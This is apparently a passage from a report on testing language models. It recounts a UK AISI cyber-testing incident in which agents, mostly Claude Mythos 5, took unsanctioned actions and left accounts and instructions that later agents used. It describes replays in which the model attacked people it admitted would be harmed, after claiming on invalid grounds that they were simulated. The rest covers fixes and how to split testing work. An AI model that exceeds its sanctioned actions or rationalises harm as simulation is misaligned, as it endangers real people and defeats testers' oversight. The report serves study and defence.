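Staff next reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, by combining automated scanning with expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. This 21% is not a reliable failure rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route,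 although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error.

To study the causes, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. One possible explanation was that the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In the replays, Mythos 5 often produced reasoning that the people were part of the exercise, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

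These results make an honest mistake less likely as a full explanation, but they do not rule it out for the original event. The people in the replays were simulated, so a model that concluded they were was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was especially prominent in Mythos 5. The investigation began with one odd stream of network traffic, and the simulated replays helped identify a failure mode that researchers can look for in any model.

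### From a failure to a repair

Automated searches can supply training data in quantities that people would struggle to write. Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to find questions that two models got wrong, then trained the models on mixtures of these and questions they got right. GPT-5.2 graded the models' answers during training and rewarded the correct ones. Scores on a separate set of difficult ProbeLLM questions rose until the training set reached 150 to 200 questions, then levelled off or fell slightly. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

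The training therefore helped with the kind of question ProbeLLM writes but did not make the models better in general. Part of the improvement on those questions may not be real, as with the retests of GPT-3's old failures, because the test set was mostly questions the models had failed before the training.

Wrong reference answers do much less harm in training than when an engineer investigates failures one at a time. If AutoDetect's training sets were as accurate as the sample that people checked, about 127 of every 1,000 examples had wrong reference answers, yet the models trained on them still improved on outside benchmarks. An engineer, by contrast, wastes an investigation on each spurious failure.

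Some fixes don't involve training. After the July incident, UK AISI began adding tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. A search that produced only training examples would not have led to any of these changes.

### Dividing the work

Lu and colleagues advise developers to use their method alongside existing tests. Their software drafts a report on the target model's strengths and failures, but people still pick the best examples. In AdaTest, people step in earlier, choosing which tests the language model should build on. At UK AISI, people noticed the problem, software helped establish its extent, and researchers designed the experiments that followed.

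The hotel chain could divide its work in a similar way. When a guest complains about a wrong check-out date, an employee can guess that leap years are the cause. A language model can then write thousands of differently worded booking requests, and a calendar program can check every date. The program makes almost no mistakes, so the chain can rerun the whole set after each update without anyone reading the answers.

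Replies to angry guests are harder to test, because no program can determine whether an apology is adequate. A judge model can pick out the replies it rates worst, but staff need to read those and a random sample of the rest to learn how often the judge flags good replies and how often it misses bad ones. Someone should also read a few ordinary conversations with no particular fault in mind. For example, neither the calendar program nor a judge looking for rudeness would detect that the assistant had started promising refunds that the chain does not give.
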